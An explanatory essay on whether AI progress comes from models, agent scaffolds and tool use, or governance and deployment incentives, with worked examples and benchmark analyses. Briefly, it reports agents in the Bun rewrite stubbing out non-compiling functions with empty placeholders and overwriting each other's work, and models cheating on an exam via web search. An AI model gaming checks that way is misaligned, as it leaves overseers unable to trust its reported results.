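# What drives AI progress: agent architectures and tool use, or governance and deployment incentives?

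## What does it mean to say that one factor drives AI progress?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement in what AI systems can do and, more loosely, the spread of those systems through work and daily life. Most of the current debate concerns systems built on large language models, which are neural networks that learn to produce text from enormous quantities of existing text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models. Engineers then add software that lets the models search, run programs and work through long tasks step by step. Investors, managers and governments influence what the companies build, who may use it and on what terms.

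Some forecasters expect agent architectures and tool use to determine how fast AI progresses over the next few years, others expect governance and deployment incentives to, and some think neither has much effect without the other. Much of this disagreement is about words. "Progress" and "drives" each have at least three meanings in this debate, and two writers who appear to contradict each other have often measured different things.

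### A coding assistant fixes a bug

Suppose a shop's website lets in anyone who leaves the password box empty. (Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing AI systems, uses nearly the same example.) A programmer at the shop asks a coding assistant to fix the problem.

The assistant is built around a *model*, a trained neural network that takes in text and puts out text. Alone, the model can explain how such holes usually arise and suggest a few lines of code, but it cannot open the shop's files or check whether the suggestion works.

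The *scaffold* is the software that makes up for this. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. It first assembles a long input for the model, containing standing instructions, a list of tools with the format for calling each, a note on which folders the assistant may change and when it must ask permission, the location of the current folder and, at the end, the programmer's request. The model then outputs either a message to the programmer or a tool call, which is structured text that specifies a tool and what to do with it, such as printing the contents of the login file. The scaffold carries out the call, appends the result to the input and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a message. For the password bug, the assistant might read the login code, edit it, run the shop's tests, find a failure,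 edit again, pass the tests and report.

*Tool use* means those calls to outside software. *Retrieval* means finding relevant documents and adding them to the input before the model answers. Here the scaffold might search the shop's code and design notes for every passage about passwords. Each model has a *context window*, a limit on the text it can handle in one call. Bolin points out that a single request could set off hundreds of tool calls, so the input has to be kept within that limit. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which engineers call compaction. An *agent* is the model and the scaffold together, taking a series of actions towards a goal and receiving their results.

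The terms "scaffolding" and "harness" don't have settled meanings. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop. Anthropic uses the two words interchangeably, and that wider sense is more useful for separating what the model contributes from what everything else contributes.

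SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test that uses real bug reports from popular Python projects, counts a fix as correct only if the failing tests now pass and no test that passed before has broken. The score measures the harness and the model working together, which is how Anthropic describes evaluating an agent. Sometimes the score can't be credited to a single model either. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, found that the command-line version of Codex divides its work among four models, while a minimal rival uses one.

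If the fix passes, whether it reaches the website depends on things outside the assistant. *Governance* covers the laws, government orders, voluntary commitments and company policies that constrain how people build and release AI. A privacy law might forbid the shop from sending files with customer records to an outside company, and the shop's own policy might require a person to approve every change to the login page. *Deployment incentives* are the revenue, competition, liability and cost that make firms release, withhold or adopt AI. The assistant may be cheap because a rival cut its price, and the shop's lawyers may worry about who pays if the fix opens a second hole. Software and rules can overlap, since the note in Codex's input about when to ask permission is both part of the scaffold and a small piece of governance.

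### Three meanings of progress

Progress can mean *capability* (what systems can do in tests), *access* (what users are able and allowed to use), or *impact* (how work and the economy change). In the shop, capability is the assistant's score on bugs like this one. Access is whether the programmers have the assistant available, with permission to work on the login code. Impact would be safer software, or the same software from fewer hours of work.

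AI capability and adoption can change independently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, reports them separately. As of February 2026, agents could reliably finish coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The leading systems had at least 700 million weekly users, but adoption was uneven even though the same systems existed for everyone. More than half the population used AI in some countries, and probably under 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The report also describes AI companies that released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Such safeguards change what customers can get from a model without reducing its underlying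 capability.

By "progress," people who argue about scaffolds nearly always mean capability, while people who stress institutions nearly always mean impact. The first group cites benchmark scores, sometimes set against the cost of reaching them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, says that benchmarks measure progress in methods and that people have mistaken them for measures of progress in applications. Narayanan's slides of the same name follow a coding example through the stages, from language models to an AI code editor to individuals who make simple apps with one.

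So a new benchmark record cannot settle the dispute between the two camps. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people should not adopt their view because a model disappoints or abandon it because of a breakthrough. Access is harder to place, because company release decisions and government rules affect it first, but having access to a model is not the same as using it. The *Guide* notes that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day.

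Even people who agree on what the words mean can disagree about whether enough capability could remove the obstacles to impact. Narayanan and Kapoor think it could not, because many of the obstacles lie outside the systems and better technical design would not remove them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which studies what might happen if AI speeds up its own development, takes seriously a case in which generations of progress fit into a short period and legal and regulatory institutions fall behind. The speed of capability growth would then matter a great deal, even to someone who cares only about impact.

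### Three meanings of "drives"

We can write the outcome of interest as $y = f(m, s, g)$, where $m$ is the model, $s$ is the scaffold, and $g$ is the set of rules under which people use them. The claim that scaffolds drive $y$ could then mean any of the following.

- *Explaining differences.* Take a collection of systems and ask how much of the spread in $y$ goes with differences in scaffold. In the simplest case the share is $\mathrm{Var}(E[y \mid s]) / \mathrm{Var}(y)$: the variance of the average outcome for each scaffold, divided by the variance of all outcomes.
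- *Making a difference if removed.* Hold the rest fixed and compute $f(m, s, g) - f(m, s_0, g)$, where $s_0$ is whatever stands in for the scaffold once it is gone.
- *Yielding the most from one more unit of effort.* Spend one more month or one more million dollars on each factor in turn, starting from where things stand today, and see which raises $y$ the most.

The answers can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. The shop tries each of two models in two scaffolds and counts how many of every 100 reported bugs get a working fix on the live site. A company rule bars the assistant from half the code, so no combination can fix more than 50.

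| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 35 | 33 |
| Weak model | 20 | 18 |

Switching models changes the number of fixes by 15 and switching scaffolds changes it by 2, so the model accounts for about 98% of the variance. The company rule accounts for none of it, because all four combinations work under the same rule. Suppose the strong model loses its scaffold and has to work in a plain chat window, where it can't see the files, and fixes drop from 35 to 2. Removing the scaffold then loses 33 fixes, while replacing the strong model with the weak one loses only 15. If the shop instead had one month of staff time for improvements, tuning either the scaffold or the model would add a fix or two, while persuading the security team to open the other half of the code would raise the count from 35 to about 70. All three calculations are correct, but the model drives the result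 in the first sense, the scaffold in the second and governance in the third.

Even the toy case shows two weaknesses in these tests. The result of the removal test depends on what replaces the removed factor. If nothing replaces the model, the count falls to zero and the model looks indispensable again. The result of the variance test depends on what happens to be in the sample. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed a public leaderboard of AI agents, concede a similar limitation in their own results. They measured scaffolds against one general-purpose scaffold, and many of the others would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. Results also depend on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that on some benchmarks models rank in much the same order under different scaffolds, while on others the order hardly carries over.

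Writers switch between the three senses, often within one piece. Gundlach and colleagues make a claim about variance. The *Guide* makes a claim about marginal effort when it recommends that people concentrate on the deployment stage. Ryan Greenblatt's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) makes two kinds of claim. Its claim about removal is that a system trained with the newest algorithms, but only as much computation as a 2023 model, would not be much worse than the best systems of May 2025. Its claim about marginal return is that extra computation at that time improved systems more when used for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, than for the initial training on text.

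### Four positions

Hans Gundlach, Zachary Brown, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson hold that scaffolds are a main source of gains. They define scaffolds broadly, to include tools, memory, written guides to particular kinds of task, and procedures such as generating several answers and keeping the best. In their data, scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance at a given price than models do, and they expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so. But they say they have too little data over time to tell whether scaffolds have improved, and a factor could explain most of the variation among today's agents while explaining little of the improvement since 2023. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim, also about variation in performance. For agents on long tasks, it treats the scaffold as the controller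 of a feedback loop, in which a small adjustment can shift the result more than a change of model would.

Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that the model matters far more than the scaffold. He wrote in May 2025 that scaffolding had brought "extremely minimal gains" in general-purpose autonomous software engineering. A commenter, Seth Herd, objected that the search company Perplexity had come fairly close to OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent for online research, in about two weeks, which left little time for training a model. Greenblatt replied that he did not particularly disagree, and that his claim covered only very general domains. He expects scaffolds to stay minor because developers can give a model a few general tools and train it to use them well, so that the model learns to do what once required an elaborate scaffold. He allowed an exception for a time when AI systems write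 large numbers of scaffolds themselves. Later work on other tasks is consistent with his view. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) found a wider spread between models than between scaffolds in nearly all of its test environments. A comparison of general-purpose agents summarised in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) also found a wider spread between models, although architecture still made a considerable difference when the model stayed the same.

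Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions set the pace of AI's impact. They distinguish between inventing methods, building products, deciding to adopt them and wider diffusion through society, and they see a speed limit at each stage, so that transformative effects take decades. This could hold even if models keep improving. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start does not show AI to be continuous with electricity or the internet. This is a fair criticism of the label "normal", but it weakens the claim about pace less, since the essay accepts that impacts may arrive gradually at first.

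Others hold that the factors work only together. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) argues that greater capability does not automatically raise productivity, which also depends on skills, management, finance and regulation, all changing at different speeds. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* makes a similar argument about technical factors, dividing an agent's performance among the model, the scaffold and the outside knowledge it can reach. Its audit of claims that AI had solved open mathematical problems found that public reports omit information needed to separate these contributions. There is also some evidence from use. Anthropic found that the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code, its coding assistant, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users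 were letting the assistant do more of what it could already do. This position risks being too vague to test, because "everything interacts" fits any result. Naming a particular interaction makes it testable, as when Gundlach and colleagues report that the same change of scaffold helps some models and harms others.

### The candidate that the question leaves out

A choice between agent architectures and governance leaves out the most obvious candidate, which is better algorithms and more *training compute*, the computation used to make a model. Greenblatt attributes AI progress to these two factors. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that developers continue to gain from training larger models, and also from newer techniques that refine a model after its initial training or let it compute for longer before it answers. Evidence that scaffolds matter less than models therefore doesn't support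 governance as the driver, since the progress may come from chips and algorithms.

This candidate also overlaps with the other two. Greenblatt lists scaffolding as one kind of algorithmic progress, so counting algorithms and scaffolds separately risks counting the same gains twice. According to Hugging Face's glossary, the harness runs many loops in parallel during training and feeds the results back to update the model, so a scaffold can change the model itself. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres in the hope of future revenue, so part of the apparent effect of compute is also an effect of deployment incentives.

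## How do tools, retrieval and groups of agents add to what a model can do?

A scaffold gets more out of a model by calling it many times and controlling what it reads at each call. Tools supply facts and test results that the model could not have produced, retrieval selects the documents it reads, and a team of agents lets several copies of a model read different things at the same time. But every extra call costs money and gives the system another chance to make a mistake.

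### The agent loop

We can write the loop that fixed the shop's password bug in a few symbols. The notation comes from a Google study of agent teams, which *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) presents to a general audience. The history $h_t$ is all the text the model can read at step $t$: the instructions, the request and everything that has happened so far. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns a history into an action, and here it is the model.

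1. The scaffold passes the history $h_t$ to the model.
2. The model chooses an action, $\alpha_t = \pi(h_t)$, such as a command that runs the shop's tests.
3. The scaffold carries out the action and collects the observation $o_t$, perhaps a message that two tests failed.
4. The scaffold adds both to the end of the history, $h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (\alpha_t, o_t)$, where $\oplus$ means joining.
5. If $h_{t+1}$ is too long for the context window, the scaffold shortens it. Then the loop starts again, until the model gives a final answer.

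This loop doesn't change the model. The agent's findings are stored in the history, and the agent loses them if the scaffold cuts that part. The model also has to reread the whole history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one), then over 50 steps the model reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) tokens, about 1.3 million, although the final history is only 50,000 tokens long. Long runs are affordable partly because providers store the processed form of text the model has already read and charge less for reusing it.

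The Google study also gives a test of whether a task needs the loop at all. Let $V_{\text{loop}}$ be the best average score that any system could reach by acting and seeing the results, and $V_{\text{once}}$ the best that any system could reach by answering in one go. The task needs the loop if

$$1 - \frac{V_{\text{once}}}{V_{\text{loop}}} > \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a threshold that depends on the task. The shop's strong model fixed 35 bugs in its scaffold and 2 in a plain chat window, so the same quantity for that one model is 1 − 2/35, or 94%. It isn't a permanent property of a task. The study's authors expect that better models may one day solve bug-fixing benchmarks like SWE-bench in a single pass, and the loop would then add little to them.

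### The same model with and without tools

For many jobs, comparing a model with and without tools is trivial, because a model that can't open files can't fix them. Exam questions are more informative, since a model can attempt them either way. *Humanity's Last Exam* consists of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on it without tools, and 64.7% when it could search the web, fetch pages and run code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gained more, from 42.7% to 60.0%, according to company figures listed in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*.

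Tools removed about 18% of Claude's failures and 30% of DeepSeek's, and the gap between the two models shrank from 14.1 points to 4.7. Search may make up for knowledge that a weaker model lacks, but two models are weak evidence for this, and each company tested its own model under different conditions. DeepSeek doesn't specify which tools it used.

The runs with and without tools may also differ in other ways. With tools, Claude could work through as many as 3 million tokens, with compaction every 50,000, so part of its gain may come from working for longer. Web searches can also turn up the exam's answers, so Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss the exam, had another model read every transcript for signs of cheating, and marked the confirmed cases wrong. In the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lowered the score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after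 an improved detector flagged three more cases. This correction is tiny, but it can only cover cheating that the detector recognises.

### Retrieval

A basic retrieval system does most of its work before anyone asks a question. Software splits the documents into chunks, typically a few paragraphs each. An embedding model, which is a separate and usually much smaller neural network, turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its training gives passages with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, the same network turns it into a vector $q$, and the software compares $q$ with the vector $c$ of every chunk, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

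$$\text{similarity}(q, c) = \frac{q \cdot c}{\|q\|\,\|c\|}$$

The system then inserts the $k$ chunks with the highest similarity into the model's input, next to the question.

*Derivation Prompting* (2026) describes a small system of this kind. Its developers tried both embeddings and a reranker, a network that processes the question and a chunk together and scores how well they match. The reranker consistently gave better results, but it has to process every chunk again for each question, which was practical only because the collection had fewer than a hundred chunks. For larger collections, engineers usually use embeddings to produce a shortlist and then apply a reranker to it.

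If the right chunk isn't in the top $k$, it never reaches the model. Suppose the programmer at the shop asks why people can log in with an empty password, and the fault is in a function called `check_credentials` with no comments. The function's text may not resemble the question much, so a search may miss it. A pipeline that searches only once, before the model has read anything, can't recover from that, but an agent can search again. It might search for "password", find a login page that calls `check_credentials`, and then search for that name. In the notation above, a search is an action $\alpha_t$ and the passages it returns are the observation $o_t$.

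An agent that can search repeatedly may not need a sophisticated search tool. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and Lumer, 2026) compared vector search with grep, a decades-old command that finds lines containing a given string. It tested agents in four harnesses on 116 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about the contents of long conversation records. Grep was generally more accurate, although scores also depended strongly on the harness and on how it presented search results to the model. With 116 questions, a score around 90% has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, so small differences in this comparison could be due to chance.

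*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports a compatible result on the same benchmark with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its agents search a memory store by embeddings and by matching words, and they answered 95.2% of questions correctly. They got 94.0% with embeddings alone, 93.4% with word matching alone, and 93.6% with only grep. Each restricted version still beat the best rival system in the comparison. The paper attributes most of the quality to how the store organises information and how the agents read it, and only the last point or two to the search method. I find the second claim better supported, because the first relies on comparisons with rival systems that differ in many ways at once.

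### Retrieval against long context windows

Some models can now take in a million tokens at once, enough for several novels, so a developer can often skip retrieval and insert everything. *Derivation Prompting* also tried this, with models that accept 200,000 tokens. But a 150,000-token book costs about 30 times as much to read as ten chunks of 500 tokens, and the developer pays that again for every question unless the processed text is stored for reuse. Models also use long inputs unevenly. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which models made better use of material near the start and end of the input than in the middle, and other work in which models handled only inputs far shorter than the advertised limit well.

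*SagaScale* (2026) tests the same models on questions about full-length novels, using one-pass retrieval, agentic retrieval or the whole text. Agentic retrieval beat one-pass retrieval for nearly every model. Supplying the whole text had no overall advantage, because some novels didn't fit in the context window. When the novel did fit, supplying the whole text beat one-pass retrieval by 10.9% on average and agentic retrieval by 4.4%. Agentic retrieval held up best, in relative terms, as the amount of distracting text grew.

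The results for small models support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. *LongR* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to find and use evidence within a long input. These models outscored several retrieval systems on LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long documents. One of the retrieval agents, R-Search-7B, scored 28.4%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The models were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval.

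Other studies disagree with one another, as *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* acknowledges. It summarizes them as showing that long context performs better when resources permit, while retrieval costs less. The paper also discusses work in which letting a model navigate a hierarchy of topics beat ordinary retrieval when the documents covered one clearly structured field, but not when they were a pool of unrelated facts. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes a compromise in which the system tries retrieval first and reads the full source only for questions that seem to need it. This can approach the quality of full reading at much lower cost.

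When text fits in the context window, retrieval mainly saves money. It is more useful for letting a model draw on collections too large for any context window, such as a big company's code, documents and email.

### Notes and compaction

A long task's history eventually outgrows the window, even if each document is short. The crudest remedy is to drop the oldest part. Compaction, which summarizes the history, loses less, but the agent may not discover until much later that it needed something the summary omitted. In the exam runs above, Claude could go through about 60 stretches of 50,000 tokens with compaction. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, depend on whether the scaffold retains earlier reasoning and compacts the history.

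An agent can also save what it has learned as notes in a file outside the history and reread them when it needs to. The file survives compaction, and other agents can use it. Jarred Sumner, the creator of the JavaScript program Bun, relied on two such files when he had agents translate Bun from one programming language to another. `PORTING.md` recorded how to translate each common pattern, and `LIFETIMES.tsv` recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. A mistake in a shared note can spread to every agent that follows it, so before the translation began, he had other agents look for faults in both files and then read the files himself.

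### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, and one failed step ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then $p^n$. An agent that gets 98% of its steps right finishes a 50-step task with probability $0.98^{50}$, about 36%. If it checks its work and fixes half its mistakes, the success rate per step rises to 99% and the chance of finishing to about 61%.

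We can also ask how long a task can be before the agent fails half the time. Setting $p^n = 0.5$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1 - p}$$

when errors are rare. That is about 34 steps at 98% and 69 steps at 99%. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can manage, so a gain of one percentage point per step can look like a leap on long tasks. The sum comes out the same whether the gain came from a better model or from a scaffold that runs tests after every edit, and for that reason a rise in task length doesn't by itself identify its cause.

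These assumptions don't hold for real tasks. Agents often notice a failed step and go back, so the formula underestimates their success rate. Steps also differ in difficulty. A task with 49 trivial steps and one step that succeeds 36% of the time has the same overall success rate as the example. Halving the error rate on the hard step would raise the overall success rate to 68%, while halving it on the trivial steps would have no effect.

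Another way to spend computation is to try the whole task several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each independent attempt has a 36% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 74% with three attempts and 89% with five. Someone still has to pick out the correct answer, and picking at random brings the success rate back to 36%. A vote helps if correct answers agree and wrong ones differ, but hurts if the same wrong answer keeps coming up.

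Even a fairly good test limits how much an agent can gain from repeated attempts. Suppose each independent attempt has probability $p$ of being correct, and the test accepts every correct answer but also a fraction $f$ of wrong ones. If the agent keeps trying until an answer passes, the Chance that this answer is correct is $p / (p + (1-p)f)$. With $p$ at 36% and $f$ at 10%, that is about 85%, however many attempts the agent makes. Repetition also helps only if later attempts can succeed where earlier ones failed. If a model always solves 36% of a set of tasks and never solves the rest, it will still solve only 36% after a thousand attempts. Repetition therefore suits programming, where tests can reject most bad answers with little effort, much better than it suits writing a legal opinion or a business plan.

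### When teams of agents help

Several agents can try the same thing independently, divide the work, or check each other. Any of these could raise the success rate, but the agents also have to spend computation on messages. The Google study, which first appeared in December 2025 and which its authors later revised, measures the balance. Kim and Liu describe 180 configurations, each of them one model in one design on one benchmark. The revised study has 260, covering six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It tests five designs:

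- *Single agent:* one model runs the loop alone.
- *Independent:* three agents work without contact, and a final step joins their outputs without checking them.
- *Centralised:* an orchestrator, which is an agent that directs others, divides the task among three agents, checks their results and combines them.
- *Decentralised:* three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer.
- *Hybrid:* an orchestrator directs the agents, who also message each other.

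All designs had the same tools, prompts and total budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per trial. This matters because teams of agents normally use far more tokens than single agents, and the extra tokens may explain their better results. The last two columns of the table below show changes relative to the single agent, averaged over models.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Worst team | Best team |
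|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% (centralised) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | −35% (independent) | +9.2% (decentralised) |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% (independent) | +5.6% (decentralised) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 34.4% | −19.2% (centralised) | +1.7% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% (independent) | −2.1% (hybrid) |
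| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% (independent) | −39.1% (hybrid) |

Using a team raised the share of financial analysis tasks completed from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%, but lowered the share of sequential planning tasks completed from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%. The average effect across all tasks was −0.3%, which is nearly meaningless because the results varied so much.

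Records of the runs suggest why the extremes are so far apart. In the financial tasks, one agent could read news and regulation, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, while the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to read the same sources one after another and ran out of room. In Minecraft, a single agent that needed a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A team of three assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all three could already see, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

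Agents working in a team use part of their token budget on messages to each other. A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, while a hybrid team took 44.3. With 4,800 tokens per trial, the single agent had roughly 670 tokens per turn for reasoning and the team had roughly 110. The study also found that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents, and it put the practical limit at three or four agents under a fixed budget.

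The study's main rule of thumb is that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of tasks. This is plausible, since a strong agent leaves less room for improvement and a team can still do just as much harm. SWE-bench Verified and PlanCraft fit the rule, but WorkBench doesn't quite, because decentralised teams improved on a single-agent score of 62.9%. The statistics are also weaker than the study's summary suggests. The rule depends on the effect of extra agents shrinking as the single agent's score rises, and that relationship is statistically significant in the ordinary calculation ($p = 0.004$) but not after adjusting for similarity between results on the same benchmark ($p = 0.105$). The finding that systems do better on tasks where a single agent does well holds after this adjustment, but it is much less surprising. The 45% figure is best treated as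 a rough guide.

The study estimates that, relative to a single agent, errors grow 17.2 times when agents work independently and nobody checks them, 7.8 times when they debate, and 4.4 times when an orchestrator checks them. These figures estimate, from the records of each run, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more tasks fail. Independent teams solved 37.0% of tasks on average, against 46.6% for single agents, so they failed about 1.2 times as often. That is still a poor result, and it agrees with the arithmetic of repeated attempts. Three tries help little if the final step can't tell which one is right, and here each try also had a smaller budget.

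The researchers fitted an equation to predict success from the model, the task and the team. Its cross-validated $R^2$ is 0.373, so it accounts for a little over a third of the variation in results that were not used in the fitting. An earlier version reached 0.513 on four benchmarks, according to the DAIR.AI Academy's summary, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. A version with only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents gets 0.360. Adding all the detailed measurements of how agents coordinate raises that by 0.013, to 0.373.

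The equation is better at ranking designs than at predicting scores. It identifies the best design in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for guessing. But when the researchers applied it to three newer models on the web research benchmark, it picked out the hybrid design for all three, and the hybrid was best for none. GPT-5.2 went from 45% alone to 48% in its best team, a difference that could easily be chance on 100 questions. Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. Reporting only the best of four teams somewhat inflates these gains, but 14 points is hard to dismiss, and it suggests that teams were still useful with better models at that point.

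### A large parallel project

Some real projects use far more than 4,800 tokens, and *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an extreme case. Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, consisted of 535,496 lines in a language called Zig. Many of its crashes and leaks came from memory-management mistakes that the compiler for another language, Rust, would reject. Sumner, whose company Anthropic had bought in December 2025, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate the whole program into Rust in 11 days in May 2026.

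Sumner did the rewrite in stages rather than with a single prompt. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* also highlights the preparation, which began with about three hours of discussion with Claude. He tried the method on 3 files before applying it to all 1,448. After that he ran about 50 workflows, each a loop for one kind of job, such as translating files, fixing compiler errors or getting tests to pass. At the peak, four workflows ran 16 agents each. Within a loop, one agent wrote code, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong.

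The agents had trouble coordinating here too. Two minutes into the main translation, they began running commands that hid or erased each other's unfinished work, and Sumner had to ban those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced the functions that didn't compile with empty placeholders. In response, he changed the loop's instructions and left the individual files to the agents.

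The finished version passed Bun's entire test suite on six platforms, with over a million checks on some of them. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at list prices and estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. Willison (2026), a programmer, provides some outside confirmation that the result works. He found a Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code that was newer than any official release, which supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic had already shipped the Rust version to customers.

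This is consistent with the Google study, in which every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent at fixing bugs. Those bugs were small, connected problems, and the agents had a fixed budget. Bun had over a thousand files that agents could translate mostly separately, and Sumner was willing to pay for speed. The agents produced 690 million tokens of output, more than 100,000 times the study's budget for one trial. They also read 72 billion tokens whose processing was already stored and 5.9 billion that had to be processed in full, so over 90% of the input got the discount for repeated text.

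The project also had an unusually good way to check its results. The old program showed what the new one should do, and its tests were written in a third language, so they applied to both versions unchanged. Even so, the compiler, the reviewers and the tests missed 19 known regressions, which the team fixed afterwards. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a Zig instruction always ran the code inside it, while its Rust counterpart skipped that code in the version built for release, so the program worked during debugging but not after release.

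Nobody repeated the port with a single agent, with an older model in the same workflows, or with Fable 5 in a simpler loop, so we can't tell how much of the result came from the model, the workflows, the tests or Sumner, who watched the output for most of the 11 days and knew the program better than anyone. Sumner credits the model and Claude Code's workflow feature, both of which his employer sells, and says he would otherwise have had to write his own harness. His figure of a year's work for three engineers is also an estimate. People who fail at something on this scale are less likely to publish the details. Few software projects start with a complete working example and a million checks, and a new product has neither.

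## How much does performance change when only the scaffold changes?

Changing only the scaffold can make no measurable difference or raise a score more than fivefold. The size of the change depends mostly on how bad the worse scaffold was. When the worse scaffold kept the model from using something it needed, such as its own earlier reasoning, a better one raised scores greatly. When both scaffolds already worked, most differences in accuracy were small, although one scaffold could still cost twice as much to run as the other.

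### One leaderboard, analysed twice

Gundlach and colleagues used data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which publishes the accuracy and cost of AI agents on benchmarks for coding, web browsing, science and customer service. On each benchmark, HAL typically runs a model in a specialist scaffold, usually built for that benchmark, and in a general scaffold that is the same for every benchmark. In the general scaffold, the model takes every action by writing Python code, so even a web search requires a short program.

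The biggest differences were in cost. At best, a specialist scaffold matched the general one's accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. The researchers estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a fixed level of performance about tenfold a year, so a 100-fold saving could equal two years of progress. But their charts plot the cheapest runs at each accuracy for each scaffold, so a 100-fold gap may be between runs of different models. Most specialist scaffolds also raised accuracy, but some needed far more tokens to do it, and a scaffold tuned to one benchmark may not work as well elsewhere.

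To find out whether models or scaffolds explain more of the differences, they started from the regression

$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln(\text{price}) + (\text{benchmark effect}) + \varepsilon$$

where $a$ is accuracy and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the other terms miss. The left side, called the logit, stretches the scale near its ends, so a rise from 94% to 95% counts nearly five times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%. Price and benchmark alone accounted for about half the variation (an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.519). The researchers then refitted the equation with a separate effect for each model, and again with a separate effect for each scaffold instead. The scaffold effects improved the fit more. Adding both sets, in either order, gave similar results.

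This finding is about accuracy *at a given price*. Better models usually cost more, so the price term absorbs some of the effect that would otherwise be attributed to models. Suppose one model solves 50% of tasks for one dollar and another solves 73% for ten dollars, and across the leaderboard a tenfold rise in price goes with exactly that rise in accuracy. The regression would find no difference between these two models, although the second solves 46% more tasks. Comparing models at a given price suits a buyer with a fixed budget, but it is the wrong comparison for explaining what made agents more capable.

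The design also lets scaffold effects fit the data more flexibly than model effects. Most specialist scaffolds appear on a single benchmark, so the regression can estimate a new scaffold effect for nearly every benchmark, but only one effect per model across all benchmarks. If a model writes excellent code but browses the web badly, a single effect can't capture both, and the regression understates the models' share of the variation.

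The general scaffold also seems to have been a poor baseline for some tasks. Zhang and colleagues list HAL results for SWE-agent, a scaffold for fixing bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the general scaffold, and GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored 46% and 12%. Each model lost 34 points in the general scaffold, more than the 22-point gap between the models. That gap was the same in both scaffolds, so the choice of scaffold didn't change which model was better. The variation due to scaffolds would have been smaller against a stronger baseline.

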